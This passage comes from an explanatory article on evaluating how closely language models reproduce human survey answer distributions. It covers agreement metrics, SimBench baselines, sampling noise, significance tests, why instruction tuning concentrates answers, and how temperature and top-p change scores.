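Most models now looked far from the practitioners, and their ranking changed markedly. Giarimpampa and colleagues explain that the models gave too much probability to rare options, which chi-square penalizes heavily because it divides by the human share. The uniform guess in the running example also gives too much probability to a rare option. It scores 0.91 on 1 − JS but only 0.50 on chi-square, and four fifths of its χ² comes from giving 25 percent to "not at all", which 5 percent of people chose.

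Some of the contrast comes from scale, since 0.91 on one measure and 0.50 on another are not comparable. The changed ranking is better evidence that the choice of measure matters, but it doesn't show that chi-square is the one to trust. With 20 practitioners, a 5 percent share is a single person, and chi-square is most sensitive where the human data are least reliable.

Metrics also disagree about newer models. *Posterior Twins* (2026), which also evaluates its authors' own system, compared models on 226 held-out items. GPT-5.5 matched the top human option on 76.2 percent of them and GPT-5.4 on 74.9 percent, a difference of three items. But GPT-5.5's Wasserstein distance was 3.99, compared with 2.59 for GPT-5.4. GPT-5.4 is therefore the better choice for estimating the percentage of people who choose each answer, though the two models are nearly equal at predicting the most popular one.

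### Scoring against a uniform guess

Because a uniform guess can score 0.70 or more, a raw agreement score is hard to interpret without knowing what the guess would have earned on the same questions. SimBench, the benchmark that Hu and colleagues presented at the ICLR conference in 2026, builds this comparison into its score. With U as the uniform distribution,

S = 100 × (1 − TV(P, Q) / TV(P, U))

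A perfect match scores 100 and a uniform guess scores 0. The example model also scores 0, because its TV is 0.30, the same as the uniform guess's. The top-option model scores −67. The formula fails when people's answers are uniform, because the denominator is zero. Hu and colleagues therefore divide by the distance between people's answers and the uniform guess, averaged over the question's whole dataset.

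SimBench combines 20 datasets, including opinion polls, personality tests, moral dilemmas, risky choices and ratings of jokes, with participants from more than 130 countries. One part has 7,167 questions about broad populations, and another has 6,343 about specific groups, such as people aged 30 to 49. Hu and colleagues tested 45 models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored highest, at 40.80 points. Most models scored below 20, and ten scored below zero, meaning a uniform guess would have done better.

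A score of 40.80 means that, on average, the model's predictions were about 59 percent as far from people's answers as a uniform guess was. Hu and colleagues describe the model's predictions as still closer to a uniform distribution than to people's answers, but readers can't infer this from the score because the formula doesn't include the distance between Q and U. The average raw distances were 0.191 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 0.348 for the uniform guess. Computing the score from these averages would give 45; the reported score is lower because SimBench rescales within each dataset before averaging.

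The average also combines very different results. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 67.2 on questions from OpinionQA and −38.2 on a set of moral dilemmas about self-driving cars. Larger models generally did better. The instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 scored −0.15 at 8 billion parameters, 16.56 at 70 billion and 28.40 at 405 billion. Longer reasoning made little difference. Instruction tuning improved scores on questions where people largely agree and worsened them where people are divided.

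SimBench, however, obtains a model's distribution without sampling repeated answers. For base models, Hu and colleagues read first-token probabilities. They asked instruction-tuned models to estimate what percentage of a group would choose each option, and scored these estimates. When they read the token probabilities of instruction-tuned models instead, the scores were much lower and often far below zero. *BehaviorBench* (2026) likewise found that most general-purpose models match human responses more closely when they describe a distribution than when an evaluator samples their answers.

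The score of 40.80 therefore measures how well Claude 3.7 Sonnet estimates survey results. It provides little evidence of how the model's own answers would be distributed over many runs. Estimating survey results depends largely on knowledge, which may explain why the SimBench scores of eight models correlated at 0.94 with their results on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning.

The top model dates from February 2025, so its score is a poor guide to what current models can do. In November 2026, Jung and An's *Grounding Language Models in Revealed Audience Behavior* still quoted 40.80 as the best result on the benchmark. *Will Scaling Improve Social Simulation with LLMs?* (2026) trained 85 models, all tiny by current standards, with increasing amounts of computation. It found that performance on most opinion and behaviour tasks improved quickly, with exceptions such as human risk aversion.

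*A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour* (2026) tested recent systems on 15 studies, using a different error measure. GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash have greater general ability than the much smaller Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, but they reproduced the human distributions less accurately. Errors for these four models ranged from 0.125 to 0.164, compared with 0.076 for Chiron, which the researchers had trained on human responses.

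#### Other baselines

A uniform guess is an easy baseline to beat. Hu and colleagues chose it because it requires no knowledge, whereas always picking the most popular answer requires knowing which answer that is. Even with that knowledge, always picking the most popular answer does worse under TV. *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models* (Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto, 2024) reports an average TV of 0.363 for the uniform guess and about 0.71 for putting all the probability on the most popular option.

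The national result is a far stricter baseline than a uniform guess for testing whether a model captures a particular group's opinions. Imam trained a model to predict how groups in about 40 European countries differ from their country's national result, which is included in the model's input. On recent opinion surveys, its average TV was 0.065. If a uniform guess were as far off on these questions as it was in SimBench, the model would score about 81 on SimBench's scale. But repeating the national result for every group gives a TV of 0.072, and against that baseline the model scores only about 10.

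Claude Opus 5 and 5.5 received the same input and did about equally well, with a TV of roughly 0.06 on a sample of 400 group results. (Imam founded the company that sells the competing model.) The national result already gave the models most of the answer, so these low distances don't show that current models have overtaken SimBench's best score.

### How few runs lower the score

Sampling noise does not cancel out in a distance such as TV, because overestimates and underestimates both add to it. Even a model whose selection probabilities exactly match the human proportions therefore gets a positive distance. Suppose both are 50, 30, 15 and 5 percent. With ten runs, the model's observed proportions can only be multiples of 10 percent, so none can equal 15 or 5 percent.

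The expected distance follows from the standard error of each option, √(p_i(1 − p_i)/N) for N runs. If the errors roughly follow a normal distribution, their average size, ignoring the sign, is √(2/π) times the standard error, or about 0.80 times. Adding these averages over the options and halving the sum gives

expected TV ≈ ½ √(2/π) Σ_i √(p_i(1 − p_i) / N) = Σ_i √(p_i(1 − p_i)) / √(2πN)

For the human distribution in the example, the four square roots are 0.500, 0.458, 0.357 and 0.218, which add up to 1.533. Dividing by √(2π), about 2.507, leaves

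expected TV ≈ 0.612 / √N

| Runs | Expected TV of a perfect model | 1 − TV | Score against a uniform guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.19 | 0.81 | 35 |
| 30 | 0.11 | 0.89 | 63 |
| 50 | 0.09 | 0.91 | 71 |
| 1,000 | 0.02 | 0.98 | 94 |

The approximation is good even for ten runs, where the exact value is 0.194. With ten runs, a model that matched people perfectly would score only about 35 out of 100 on this question.

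Meister and colleagues measured the same effect on real survey questions. They drew 30 answers from each true human distribution and found an average TV of 0.115, close to the 0.112 that the formula gives for the invented question. The close match is partly luck, because their questions differ in their number of options and in how divided people are, but a TV of roughly this size is expected. The sum of square roots in the formula is largest when all K options are equally likely, where it equals √(K − 1). At 30 draws, this limits the expected TV to about 0.07 with two options, 0.13 with four and 0.15 with five.

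The formula also shows why some models need more runs than others. A model that always gives the same answer has no sampling noise, so one run is enough. *A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management* (2026) compared smaller samples with a reference of 300 runs and found more variability when a model's answers were more spread out. It concluded that no single number of runs suits every case.

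This puts models with varied answers at a disadvantage. Suppose people split 90 to 10 on a question with two options. A model that always picks the majority answer has a TV of 0.10, however many runs the evaluator uses. A model whose selection probabilities match the human split exactly has an expected TV of 0.118 with five runs, so on average it looks worse than the first model. With ten runs its expected TV falls to 0.07, and it looks better.

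Noise also inflates the distance more for good models than for bad ones. When a model's selection probability is far from the human proportion, errors mostly cancel, because some bring the estimate closer to that proportion and others take it further away. With ten runs, the expected TV of the example model rises only from 0.30 to about 0.32, while a perfect model's rises from 0 to 0.19, so more than half of the true gap between them disappears. Using few runs can therefore make models look more alike than they are, and an evaluator who cannot do more runs should at least report the distance that a perfect model would have received.

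### Testing whether the distributions differ

Another way to deal with noise is to test whether chance alone could explain the difference. Hong, Caldas and Liu (2025), in *Hypothesis Testing for Quantifying LLM-Human Misalignment in Multiple Choice Settings*, argue that the choice of distance measure is arbitrary and that there is no objective standard for which values count as large. They instead test the null hypothesis that the human and model answers come from the same distribution.

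Their main test compares counts. Let h_j and m_j be the numbers of people and runs that chose option j, n_h and n_m the total numbers of people and runs, and c_j the option's share when all the answers are pooled. Then

T = Σ_j [ (h_j − n_h c_j)² / (n_h c_j) + (m_j − n_m c_j)² / (n_m c_j) ]

Each term compares an actual count with the count expected if people and the model had the same probabilities. To find out how large T could be by chance, Hong and colleagues pool all the answers, shuffle them, split them into two groups of the original sizes and calculate T again. They repeat this many times. The p-value is the share of shuffles that produce a larger T than the real data, and they reject the null hypothesis if it is below 0.05.

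In the running example, with 100 people and 100 runs, T is about 21. If the two distributions were equal, T would exceed roughly 7.8 in only 5 percent of cases, so the test rejects equality.

The second test, the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, uses the largest gap between the running totals, which is 0.30 in the example. With 100 answers on each side, it rejects equality when the gap is above 0.19. The running totals depend on the order of the options, but many questions have options without a meaningful order. Hong and colleagues raise this objection against earth mover's distance, and it also applies to this test.

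The researchers applied both tests to GPT-3.5-Turbo, a model now long outdated, on 498 OpinionQA questions that divide demographic groups. Each prompt told the model to answer as a member of a group, such as someone from the Northeast. For every group, the first test rejected equality on at least 75 percent of the questions. A perfect model would fail about 5 percent of the time, so this is strong evidence of a mismatch. Failures were more common where people disagreed more. The test rejected equality for nearly every group on the questions with the most varied human answers, and for about 35 percent of groups on the questions with the least varied answers.

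More recent studies report similar rejection rates. *Synthetic social data* (2025) compared six models with the World Values Survey and found significant differences in 94.4 percent of its 90 comparisons. In *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026), a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test rejected equality on 20 of 22 questions for a model without special training.

A rejection doesn't measure how large the difference is, though. If the shares stay the same, T grows in proportion to the amount of data. With a quarter as many people and runs, the example's T would be about 5.2 and the test would not reject equality, although the model would be just as wrong. With about 4,800 answers on each side, a difference of two percentage points on an evenly split yes-or-no question becomes significant, but few users of a simulated survey would care about it. An evaluator can therefore make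 almost any model fail by adding runs and respondents, or help it pass by using few of both.

Tests of equality can also miss progress. *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* includes two models fine-tuned on earlier survey data. Their answers varied almost as much as people's: the average variance was 0.09, compared with 0.10 for people and 0.06 for the model without fine-tuning. Yet the test rejected equality on 21 of the 22 questions for one fine-tuned model and on all 22 for the other, slightly more often than for the model without fine-tuning. It is more informative to report a distance with its uncertainty and use the test only to check that the difference is not just noise.

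### How closely people match themselves

Human proportions also come from samples, so no model can be expected to match them exactly. One way to estimate the highest realistic score is to split the respondents randomly into two halves and calculate the agreement between them. If a model agrees with people as closely as the two halves agree with each other, there is little evidence in the data that it differs from them.

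The same approximation gives the expected distance. With n respondents, each half has n/2, and the difference between the halves has twice the standard error of a full-sample estimate. For the example distribution, this gives

expected split-half TV ≈ 1.22 / √n

A model whose probabilities matched the population's true proportions would have a smaller distance from the full sample, about 0.61/√n, because only the sample would be noisy.

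| Respondents | Split-half TV | TV of a perfect model against the full sample |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.27 | 0.14 |
| 140 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| 1,000 | 0.04 | 0.02 |

Split-half agreement is thus a somewhat low ceiling, so a very good model could exceed it without anything being wrong. The ceiling is so high for a national poll that it hardly matters, but for small groups it can matter more than the differences under study.

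Rennard and Xypolopoulos (2026), in *Large language models simulate intersectional synthetic identities*, compared eight models with groups of Pew survey respondents. Each group had at least 20 people and was defined by up to three traits. The average TV from the whole population was 0.088 for a religious group and 0.039 for men or women. On the example question, sampling noise alone would give a group of 20 a distance of 0.14, which is larger than both averages. Rennard and Xypolopoulos therefore estimate the noise explicitly and warn that ignoring it produces spurious findings.

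They also estimated a ceiling for a less familiar score. It tests whether the difference between people with two traits, such as Black Republicans, and the national answer is better explained by the sum of the two traits' separate effects or by one trait alone. For real groups of at least 100 people, the sum explained the difference better in 44.4 percent of cases. This is close to the ceiling, because simulations showed that sampling noise would limit even a perfectly additive population to 49.3 percent. GPT-4o-mini reached 9.3 percent on the same groups, against its own ceiling of 29.7 percent.

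A model's distance from the population can also be expressed more intuitively as a number of human respondents. *Synthetic social data* found that even very small and possibly biased human samples came closer to the full survey results than the models did. The formula for few runs applies to people too, so it can give the number of randomly chosen respondents who would, on average, be as far from the population as a given model is. For the example model, with a TV of 0.30, that number is about four.

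## Why instruction-tuned models tend to repeat one answer

Instruction-tuned models often score badly against survey results because they give the same answer in nearly every run, even on questions that divide people. A model may do this because it lacks information about how opinions vary, or it may have that information and still not vary its answers to match. Jang and colleagues separated these explanations by telling models which distribution to reproduce, so the task required no knowledge of public opinion.

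GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, was prompted 200 times at temperature 1 to answer A with a probability of 70 percent and B with a probability of 30 percent. It answered A every time. When the percentages were swapped, it answered B every time, so the instruction did affect the answer. Under another prompt, it was supposed to give the numbers 1 and 5 equally often and never 2, 3 or 4. It avoided the three forbidden numbers but also never gave a 5.

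Software draws the token, so the model only has to give the two letters the right probabilities. For a 70/30 split, their logits should differ by ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. They differed by 14.75, which makes A about 2.5 million times as likely as B. The difference was only 6.50 when the prompt didn't mention a distribution, so asking for varied answers made the model's answer more certain. Producing a 70/30 split by changing the temperature would require a temperature of about 17, but OpenAI's interface allows at most 2.

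Writing out a sampling procedure didn't help much. In one version of the prompt, the model had to write down a random number between 0 and 1 and choose A if it was below 0.7. This would work if the numbers were random, but they all fell between 0.23 and 0.65, so the procedure always led to A. Jang and colleagues tried seven corrections, including worked examples and an explicit warning about the bias. Across five target distributions, the average total variation distance (TV) was 0.52 without a correction and 0.43 with the best one.

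The researchers repeated the basic test on five other models. The table also gives the number each model chose most often when asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100.

| Model | Most common number | TV, fair coin | TV, 70/30 split | Average TV, five targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 42 (78% of runs) | 0.48 | 0.30 | 0.52 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 53 (89%) | 0.27 | 0.14 | 0.47 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47 (100%) | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.47 |
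| DeepSeek V3.2 | 1 (33%) | 0.46 | 0.30 | 0.39 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 42 (91%) | 0.06 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| GPT-5.4 | 73 (11%) | 0.20 | 0.13 | 0.29 |

With 200 runs, a model whose probabilities matched the two-option targets exactly would still have a TV of about 0.03 because of sampling noise. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave the same coin-flip result every time, while Gemini 3 Flash came close to an even split. GPT-5.4, from March 2026, had the lowest average TV but still missed most targets by a wide margin. The differences between developers fit the *CogGym* results, in which GPT-5.2 reproduced far more of the variability among people than Claude Opus did. All these models now have successors, so the table is better evidence that concentration on one answer varies between models than of how severe it is today.

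### Simulated respondents

Survey simulations usually add a persona to the prompt, a short description of the person the model is meant to answer as. Jang and colleagues used personas that specified race, sex, age, education, income and party. They ran 100 combinations of a persona and an OpinionQA question through GPT-4o, 50 times each. For 57 percent of the combinations, all 50 answers were the same. For 80 percent, one answer accounted for more than 90 percent of the runs.

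A real person who heard the same question twice would usually give the same answer, so a model that repeats itself isn't necessarily making a mistake. But many people share the same six traits, and they disagree with each other. Suppose a population has two equal groups, and 70 percent of one group and 55 percent of the other say yes, for 62.5 percent overall. If each persona always gives its group's majority answer, 100 percent of the simulated answers are yes, and the total variation distance (TV) from the human answers is 0.375.

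The errors can also cancel out. If the second group said yes 45 percent of the time, the same method would give an even split overall, close to the true 57.5 percent. But it would show the two groups in complete disagreement when they actually differed by 25 points.

On 100 OpinionQA questions, with one answer from each of 100 personas, the average total variation distance (TV) from the Pew results was 0.46. When Jang and colleagues instead drew the personas for each question from the people who had answered it, the TV was 0.48, so an unrepresentative set of personas does not explain the poor match.

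### What post-training changes

The same researchers compared base models with their instruction-tuned versions on the five target distributions.

| Model | Average TV, base | Average TV, instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.19 | 0.34 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.20 | 0.54 |

The base models weren't good at the task either. Each missed both uneven five-option targets by at least 0.30. The tuned Llama model did better than its base version on the 70/30 split, with a TV of 0.02 against 0.15.

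This comparison is imperfect because the base models received three worked examples in the prompt and the tuned models received none. Jang and colleagues removed this difference in a further experiment that used the same prompt throughout. They subtracted a base model's parameters from those of its tuned version, then added different amounts of this change back to the base model. For Qwen2.5, the TV was 0.20 with none of the change, 0.29 with half, 0.46 with all of it and 0.52 with 125 percent. The probability of the most likely answer rose from 0.59 to 0.95. Since only the parameters differed, this is good evidence that instruction tuning causes much of the concentration in this model.

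The developers of OLMo-2, an open model, released a version from each stage of its training, which makes it possible to follow the change.

| Stage | What the model learns from | Average TV |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | Ordinary text | 0.236 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Example answers | 0.321 |
| Direct preference optimisation | Pairs of a better and a worse answer | 0.411 |
| Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards | Rewards for answers that software can check | 0.442 |

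Training on example answers raised the distance by 0.085, training on preference pairs raised it by 0.090, and the last stage added 0.031. Each stage builds on the one before, so these numbers don't show what any method would do alone. Mistral's developers describe its post-training as supervised fine-tuning without human-feedback rewards, yet its tuned version was also much worse than its base model. So no single training method seems to be responsible.

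Additional training doesn't always have this effect. Qwen2.5-Coder started from the same base model as the tuned Qwen2.5 and was then trained on trillions more tokens that were not instructions. Its TV was 0.17, slightly better than the base model's 0.20. But all the base models in these experiments have 7 or 8 billion parameters, and nobody has published the same comparison for the largest models that Jang and colleagues tested.

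### Why rewarding the best answer concentrates probability

A base model learns to predict text by minimising a loss. If a share p_i of texts continue with option i and the model gives that option probability q_i, the average loss is

L = −Σ_i p_i log q_i

This is lowest when q_i = p_i for every option. If 70 percent of the relevant texts continue with A and 30 percent with B, the model minimizes it by giving A a probability of 70 percent.

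Training on rewards has a different optimum. If option i earns a reward r_i, the expected reward is

R = Σ_i q_i r_i

The model maximises R by always choosing the option with the highest reward, however small its lead. For the invented question about trust, suppose raters approve of an answer only if they would have chosen it themselves. A model that always says "a great deal" then receives approval 50 percent of the time, compared with 36.5 percent for a model that exactly reproduces people's proportions (0.50² + 0.30² + 0.15² + 0.05²). Reward training would therefore push a perfectly representative model towards repeating the most popular answer.

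Developers often limit this effect by penalising the model for moving too far from its starting point. If β is the strength of the penalty and q_i⁰ the starting probability of option i, the best distribution is

q_i ∝ q_i⁰ × exp(r_i / β)

If the starting model matches people exactly, training with a weak penalty of β = 0.1 raises the probability of "a great deal" from 50 to about 92 percent and lowers that of "not at all" from 5 to 0.1 percent. With β = 1, "a great deal" rises only to 57 percent.

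Hu and colleagues attribute the concentration to the direction of the Kullback-Leibler divergence. Pretraining minimises the divergence from the data to the model, which heavily penalises a model for giving too little probability to answers that occur in the data. Reward training minimises the divergence from the model to a target distribution that favours high-reward answers, so the model can give some acceptable answers almost no probability while adding little to the divergence. This reasoning is most convincing when a model cannot represent the whole target. With four answer options, a model can represent any distribution, and both divergences are zero when it matches the target exactly. For survey questions, the rewards that shape the target therefore probably matter more than the direction of the divergence.

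Rewards can't be the whole explanation, because supervised fine-tuning also made answers more concentrated. Supervised fine-tuning uses the same kind of loss as pretraining and could preserve varied answers if its examples contained them in the right proportions. But the examples typically pair each prompt with one carefully chosen answer, which may teach a model to favour one answer on new prompts too.

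*From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* (Lake, Choi and Durrett, 2025) takes a more favourable view of the loss of variety, arguing that tuned models mostly leave out poor answers and combine the content of several base-model answers into one. A chatbot can present several views in a single reply, but not when the prompt asks for one letter. Multiple-choice tests may therefore exaggerate how much variety ordinary users lose, although the loss is real for anyone who uses the model to simulate a survey.

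If the training target causes the problem, training on varied human answers should reduce it. *BehaviorBench* provides evidence that it does. Centaur-70B is a Llama model fine-tuned on people's choices in psychology experiments. Across nine tasks, the standard deviation of its answers averaged 93 percent of the human value, compared with 53 to 70 percent for six general-purpose models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. However, Claude Opus 5 was closer to the human averages, differing from them by 0.26 human standard deviations, compared with 0.38 for Centaur.

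Results from two pairs of Socrates models, which learned from social-science survey data, are also consistent with this explanation. *BehaviorBench* tested how well the models could use people's demographics to predict their answers to personality questions on a five-point scale. The versions with supervised fine-tuning did better, with Wasserstein distances of 0.55 and 0.69 scale points, compared with 0.93 and 1.01 for the versions with preference optimisation. This advantage did not hold on every task.

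Jang and colleagues suggest rewarding groups of answers instead of single ones. A model could then earn a high reward only if its answers over many runs had the right proportions. They have not tested this idea.

### Questions that unite or divide people

A model that always gives the same answer still matches people closely when most of them choose that answer. If 95 percent of people choose it, the total variation distance (TV) between the model and people is only 0.05.

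Hu and colleagues found the same pattern in SimBench. They compared 13 base models with their instruction-tuned versions and grouped the questions by normalised entropy, which is the entropy of people's answers divided by its maximum possible value. Where people nearly all agreed, the tuned models scored up to 40 points higher. This advantage shrank steadily as disagreement increased and disappeared at a normalised entropy of about 0.8, which on a question with two options is a split of about 76 to 24. Above that, the tuned models scored lower than the base models. People's answers in the trust example have a normalised entropy of 0.82, so tuning should make little difference there.

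The relationship looks almost perfectly linear, with a correlation of −0.94, but this describes averages over groups of questions, and individual questions could vary much more. Hu and colleagues also estimated that the drop in entropy from tuning lowered the models' scores by 1.74 points on average, while tuning's other effects, probably including better instruction following, raised them by 6.46.

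SimBench scores base models by token probabilities but tuned models by the percentages they write out. The fall in accuracy after tuning on questions where people disagree could therefore come partly from the change in scoring method.

More reasoning did not improve SimBench scores much. Raising the reasoning effort of OpenAI's o4-mini from low to high increased its score from 27.77 to 28.99, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score fell from 40.80 to 39.46 with a budget of 4,000 reasoning tokens. Asking GPT-4.1 to reason step by step lowered its score from 34.55 to 33.11, and DeepSeek-V3's score barely changed. Hu and colleagues suspect that careful reasoning is a poor model of people's quick, intuitive answers. These scores are based on percentages the models stated, so they do not show whether reasoning makes a model's repeated answers more or less varied.

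### Ordinary predictors also narrow the spread

Other prediction methods can also produce a narrow spread of answers. *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* (Ku, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares three open-weight language models with standard statistical methods, using a Taiwanese election survey of 1,206 respondents. Each language model received a respondent's demographics, their answers to 28 questions and the overall distribution of answers, then predicted that person's answers to 14 other questions. A random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees, learned from about 960 respondents and predicted how the rest would answer the same 14 questions.

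| Method | Exact answers predicted | Spread compared with people's |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 58.3% | 0.72 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 52.1% | 0.84 |
| gpt-oss 120B | 51.3% | 0.85 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 47.6% | 0.67 |
| Logistic regression, demographics only | 47.0% | 0.38 |

The last column shows the standard deviation of the predictions divided by that of the real answers. The random forest was the most accurate method, but two of the language models preserved more of the spread. Removing the models' training to refuse requests didn't consistently restore the spread. The ratio rose from 0.85 to 0.90 for gpt-oss but fell from 0.84 to 0.76 for Qwen3.5 and from 0.67 to 0.45 for Gemma 3.

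Statistics offers a simple reason why predictions vary less than people do. Let Y be a person's answer on a numerical scale and X the information available about that person. The variance of Y has two parts:

Var(Y) = Var(E[Y | X]) + E[Var(Y | X)]

The first part is variation between people about whom the predictor has different information, and the second is disagreement among people who look the same to the predictor. A method that gives one average prediction for each set of information leaves out the second part entirely. Choosing the most likely answer usually has a similar effect. More variation is lost when the information is weak, which fits the very low ratio for logistic regression.

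Ku and colleagues conclude that the narrow spread comes partly from the prediction task. Their evidence suggests that post-training is not to blame for every narrow set of simulated answers. But they measured variation across hundreds of respondents, not across repeated runs of one prompt, so their result does not explain why GPT-4o answers A 200 times when prompted for a 70/30 split, or why the problem grows with instruction tuning.

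A random forest can also output a probability for each answer, and software can sample from those probabilities to restore much of the missing variation. A similar approach is possible with a language model that can describe a distribution accurately.

### Describing a distribution and sampling from it

Jang and colleagues asked GPT-4o to estimate the percentage of people who would choose each answer, in a single call without personas. On the 100 OpinionQA questions, these estimates had an average TV of 0.22, compared with 0.46 for the simulated respondents. The model had much more information about public opinion than its repeated answers showed.

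Describing did better than sampling even on the 25 questions where the model's descriptions were least accurate, with a TV of 0.34 against 0.49. This is a hard test for describing because it uses only that method's worst results.

The model also succeeded when it wrote a list of 20 answers in one call. For the five artificial targets, the lists had an average TV of 0.03. The answers in a list weren't independent samples, though. They came in nearly the same order every time, and for a fair coin the model mostly alternated between heads and tails. Each new answer in a list can depend on the earlier ones, so the model can arrange them in the right proportions. It can't do this across separate runs, and when Jang and colleagues asked for a list of only one answer, the original problem returned. The newer models in their appendix also wrote accurate lists, with a TV of at most 0.05 on any target.

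Meister and colleagues described this gap in 2024. They measured each model's distribution in up to three ways: from the probabilities of the answer letters, from a sequence of 30 answers written in one call, and from percentages that the model stated. In a preliminary test, they told a model the probability that a biased coin would land on heads. The token probabilities for heads and tails were often far from the given bias, while the sequences and stated percentages were much closer.

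The researchers then asked five models to represent the opinions of particular groups. The questions came from OpinionQA, GlobalOpinionQA and a new survey in which 346 people rated how likely they were to read certain books. The table gives the average TV. Lower values mean the models' answers were closer to the human answers.

| Model | Stated percentages | Sequence of 30 | Token probabilities |
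|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Opus | 0.226 | 0.325 | not tested |
| GPT-4 | 0.229 | 0.278 | 0.550 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.244 | 0.328 | 0.495 |
| Anthropic Haiku | 0.254 | 0.309 | not tested |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.291 | 0.318 | 0.455 |

Every model beat the uniform guess, which scored 0.363, with stated percentages, but none did with token probabilities. Among the three models with token probabilities, GPT-4 did best with stated percentages and worst with token probabilities, while GPT-3.5 Turbo did the opposite. Sampling noise explains some of the gap between sequences and stated percentages, but not the poor results for token probabilities.

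Crowd workers who estimated other people's answers on OpinionQA and the book survey had an average TV of 0.250, compared with 0.204 for GPT-4. Meister and colleagues point out that nobody would base a serious survey on participants' guesses about what others think.

The 2024 preprint's average TV of about 0.71 for always choosing the most popular answer appears to be wrong. For one question, this distance is 1 minus the share of people who chose that answer, so an average of 0.71 implies an average top share of only 29 percent. That would limit the uniform guess's average TV to 0.12 on four-option questions and about 0.30 on five-option questions, but the preprint reports 0.363 for the uniform guess. A missing factor of one half would explain the discrepancy and put the correct value near 0.35, about level with the uniform guess. The 0.71 figure is therefore weak evidence that always choosing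 the most popular answer does worse than the uniform guess.

*BehaviorBench* found the gap in much newer general-purpose models and the opposite pattern in models trained on human behaviour. In one task, models predicted people's first moves in economic games, with all moves on a scale from 0 to 100. For Claude Opus 5, the average Wasserstein distance was 26.7 when the researchers sampled its answers and 8.9 when it described the distribution. For Centaur-70B, it was 16.9 with sampling and 32.3 with description. Across all nine tasks, Centaur ranked second by sampling and last by description.

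Centaur was trained to produce individual human choices, not to summarise them. It may also have lost some general skills, since it answered 38 percent of questions correctly in an economics contest, compared with 66 percent for the general-purpose Llama 3.3 70B. Across all the models that *BehaviorBench* tested both ways, the two rankings had a correlation of 0.51, so models that described human behaviour well tended to sample it better too, but with many exceptions.

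A model's sampled score measures how its own choices vary, while its described score measures how well it estimates other people's choices. Sampling matters for the answers that users receive and for simulations in which each artificial person has to act. Description is more useful to someone who only needs to forecast a survey result. An evaluator can greatly improve a model's score by switching from one method to the other, without changing the model's behaviour.

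Software can also draw individual answers from a described distribution, which avoids the model's tendency to repeat itself. The simulated answers are then only as accurate as the description. Jang and colleagues note that researchers cannot verify that accuracy in advance for a new population without survey results.

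## What temperature does to the score

Raising the temperature flattens a model's probabilities, so a model that repeats one answer too often will repeat it less. For the invented question about trust, raising the temperature alone can turn a poor match with people's answers into a very good one. The table applies the temperature formula to the model's probabilities of 80, 15, 4 and 1 percent and compares the results with people's proportions of 50, 30, 15 and 5 percent.

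| Temperature | A great deal | A fair amount | Not much | Not at all | 1 − TV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 96.4% | 3.4% | 0.2% | 0.02% | 0.54 |
| 1 | 80% | 15% | 4% | 1% | 0.70 |
| 1.5 | 65.9% | 21.6% | 8.9% | 3.6% | 0.84 |
| 2 | 56.5% | 24.5% | 12.6% | 6.3% | 0.92 |
| 2.5 | 50.3% | 25.8% | 15.2% | 8.7% | 0.96 |
| 5 | 37.3% | 26.7% | 20.5% | 15.5% | 0.84 |
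| Very high | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 0.70 |

The score peaks at about 0.96 near temperature 2.5. Above that temperature, the leading answer gets too little probability and the rare answers get too much, so the score falls towards the 0.70 that a uniform guess scores. The model scores 0.84 at both 1.5 and 5, although its probabilities are too concentrated at 1.5 and too spread out at 5.

No single temperature makes this model match people exactly. Temperature raises the ratio between two options' probabilities to the power 1/T, so matching the human ratio for options i and j requires

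T = ln(q_i / q_j) / ln(p_i / p_j)

where q is the model's probability at temperature 1 and p is the human proportion. The first two options require a temperature of 3.3, the second and third 1.9, and the last two 1.3. Any one setting is a compromise, and the best compromise depends on the measure. Total variation distance (TV) favours a temperature of about 2.5, and Kullback-Leibler divergence from people to the model favours about 2.2.

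A higher temperature can also improve the score of a model whose most likely answer differs from the majority's. Suppose 70 percent of people select "yes" and the model selects "no" 80 percent of the time, for a score of 0.50. Raising the temperature moves the model towards an even split and the score of 0.80 that a uniform guess would get, but it never makes "yes" the more likely answer.

### Top-p truncation

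Top-p, another sampling setting, keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose combined probability reaches a threshold and discards the rest. With a threshold of 0.9, the example model keeps only "a great deal" and "a fair amount", which together have 95 percent of the probability. Rescaling raises their shares to 84.2 and 15.8 percent, and the score falls from 0.70 to 0.66.

The other two options now have a probability of exactly zero, so no number of runs would produce them. Since 20 percent of people chose one of these options, the score cannot exceed 0.80, however the model divides its answers between the remaining two. Software usually applies temperature before top-p, so the two settings interact. At temperature 2, the first three options remain and the score is 0.90 instead of 0.92, while at 0.5 only the first remains. Evaluators therefore need to report top-p along with temperature,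 especially if they care about minority opinions, which truncation removes first.

### What temperature cannot change

When each option is a single token and the prompt is fixed, temperature never changes the order of the options' probabilities, so it cannot change their rank correlation with human selection proportions. The measured ranks can still change because of sampling noise. At temperature 10, the example model's probabilities are only three to five percentage points apart, so 50 runs would often put the options in the wrong order. At temperature 0.5, the two rarest answers would usually both be missing from the sample, which would leave them tied.

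This guarantee fails when a model reasons before answering, because temperature then affects every token of the reasoning. Suppose the reasoning can begin in three ways. One has a probability of 40 percent and always leads to no, while the other two have 30 percent each and always lead to yes. At temperature 1, the model says yes 60 percent of the time. Near temperature 0, it always takes the single most likely route and says no. The two answers are equally likely when

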